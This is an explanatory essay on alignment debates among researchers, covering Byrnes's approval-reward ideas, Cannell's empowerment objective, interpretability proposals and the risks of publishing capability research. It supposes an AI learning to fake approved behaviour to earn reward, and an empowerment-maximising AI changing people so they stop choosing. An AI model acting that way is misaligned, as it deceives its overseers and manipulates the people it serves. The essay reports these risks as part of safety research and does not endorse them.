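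If developers rewarded an AI only for outward signs of approval, it could learn to fake the behaviour that earns them. Byrnes therefore wants rewards to depend partly on what the system is thinking, as he believes the brain's do. His approach to safety requires some access to the learned model, but much less than would be needed to interpret it fully.

One reader questioned whether approval reward is what stops people from scheming. He suspected that the reason is a combination of simpler instincts, such as liking smiles, and growing up among people of similar ability, who are worth cooperating with. If so, this would be bad news for AI safety, because a system much more capable than its owners might not learn to cooperate with them. Byrnes also allows that kindness might require a human body and childhood. He believes a solution probably exists and that he is making gradual progress, but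 thinks the right attitude for now is "pessimism and panic".

### Cannell's more hopeful view

Cannell agrees with Byrnes about much of this. He had independently proposed a similar mechanism, in which a crude innate detector helps the brain find the better version of the same concept that it later learns. He also wants to study human altruism and build it into AI. But he expects this to be easier than Byrnes does, partly because he thinks people have fewer innate social drives. Byrnes guesses that Cannell has about 5 innate reactions in mind, while Byrnes himself expects about 30.

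Cannell's other source of hope is a goal that doesn't require a list of human values. He would build AI that increases people's empowerment, which roughly means the range of things they will be able to do in future. In a simple, predictable world, this has a standard measure:

empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes a person can bring about)

Cannell argues that an AI could serve people's values without knowing them if it increased their empowerment, which measures how many outcomes they can choose between. Almost anything people might want in the long run is easier to get with more options. A woman who could spend the evening in any of eight ways has 3 bits of empowerment, but she would have none if a household robot locked her in a room where only one outcome was possible.

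Byrnes objected that people want options in order to use them. Once the woman settles down to a film, she has given up seven other possible evenings. An AI that maximised only her options might discourage her from ever choosing, or even change her so that she no longer wanted to. He also imagined a system of contracts that worked better than trust and friendship. An AI that maximised empowerment might introduce the contracts and remove people's feelings of trust and friendship, but he wants those feelings to survive.

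Cannell replied that the AI should also learn what people want in the short term, and should have a cautious definition of humanity that prevents it from changing people too much. Alternatively, it could maximise people's empowerment as of 2048 and ignore how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that a fixed date would avoid this particular problem. But Cannell's first two suggestions bring back much of the original difficulty, since engineers would again have to tell the AI what people enjoy and which changes would make them less human.

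Cannell also suggested two ways to use interpretability directly. Researchers could find the part of a trained system that represents other people's values, extract it, and use it as the goal for the next system, or they could listen to an AI's inner monologue. Byrnes thought both ideas were worth trying but that neither was guaranteed to work. He noted that his own inner monologue is full of made-up terms that mean nothing to anyone else, and that he may use the same words for very different thoughts.

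Cannell supports his simpler picture of human drives with experiments in which curiosity helps machines learn and with studies of curiosity in animals. The mouse circuits for loneliness and mating give Byrnes some support, because they show that mammals have specific social drives. But they don't show how many such drives people have or which ones are necessary for kindness. Neither man can point to an artificial agent that became very capable and remained kind because of the rewards he recommends.

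### What researchers should publish

These views lead Byrnes to study social instincts rather than how the cortex learns. Publishing an account of how the cortex learns would help anyone build a powerful agent, including people with no plan for making it safe. Work on social instincts could help make an agent kind, and it would add much less to the agent's power, since he thinks intelligence doesn't need those instincts. He also considers the subject neglected. His impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how brains learn from rewards and practically none on how the brain determines what is rewarding. In AI, he guesses that perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making RL agents more powerful as into making them safe.

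The division isn't exact. Curiosity is also a reward, and Byrnes lists it among the few interesting ideas to come out of reward design, but it makes agents more capable whether or not anyone makes them safe. This may be why he gives general research on reward functions four stars out of five and reserves five for research that targets safety.

Ruthenis has a harder problem, because the method he wants to develop is itself powerful. A reader warned that a world model better than today's would be valuable to anyone who wanted to connect it to an RL agent, as developers had quickly done with transformers. Ruthenis agreed that specific designs for strong compression algorithms shouldn't be public. He would share them only with useful contributors who understand the risks and can keep quiet, much as companies protect commercial secrets. The reader replied that AI researchers are notoriously bad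 at this, and that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have made similar promises when they started.

Byrnes said he could grudgingly accept secret work on something like the cortex's algorithm if the researcher was careful enough and had good judgement, but joked that he wasn't sure he could vouch for his own judgement. Forch's proposal would face the same difficulty if it succeeded. If its developers can separate a world model from its policy, anyone who obtains a copy of the model can give it a different one.
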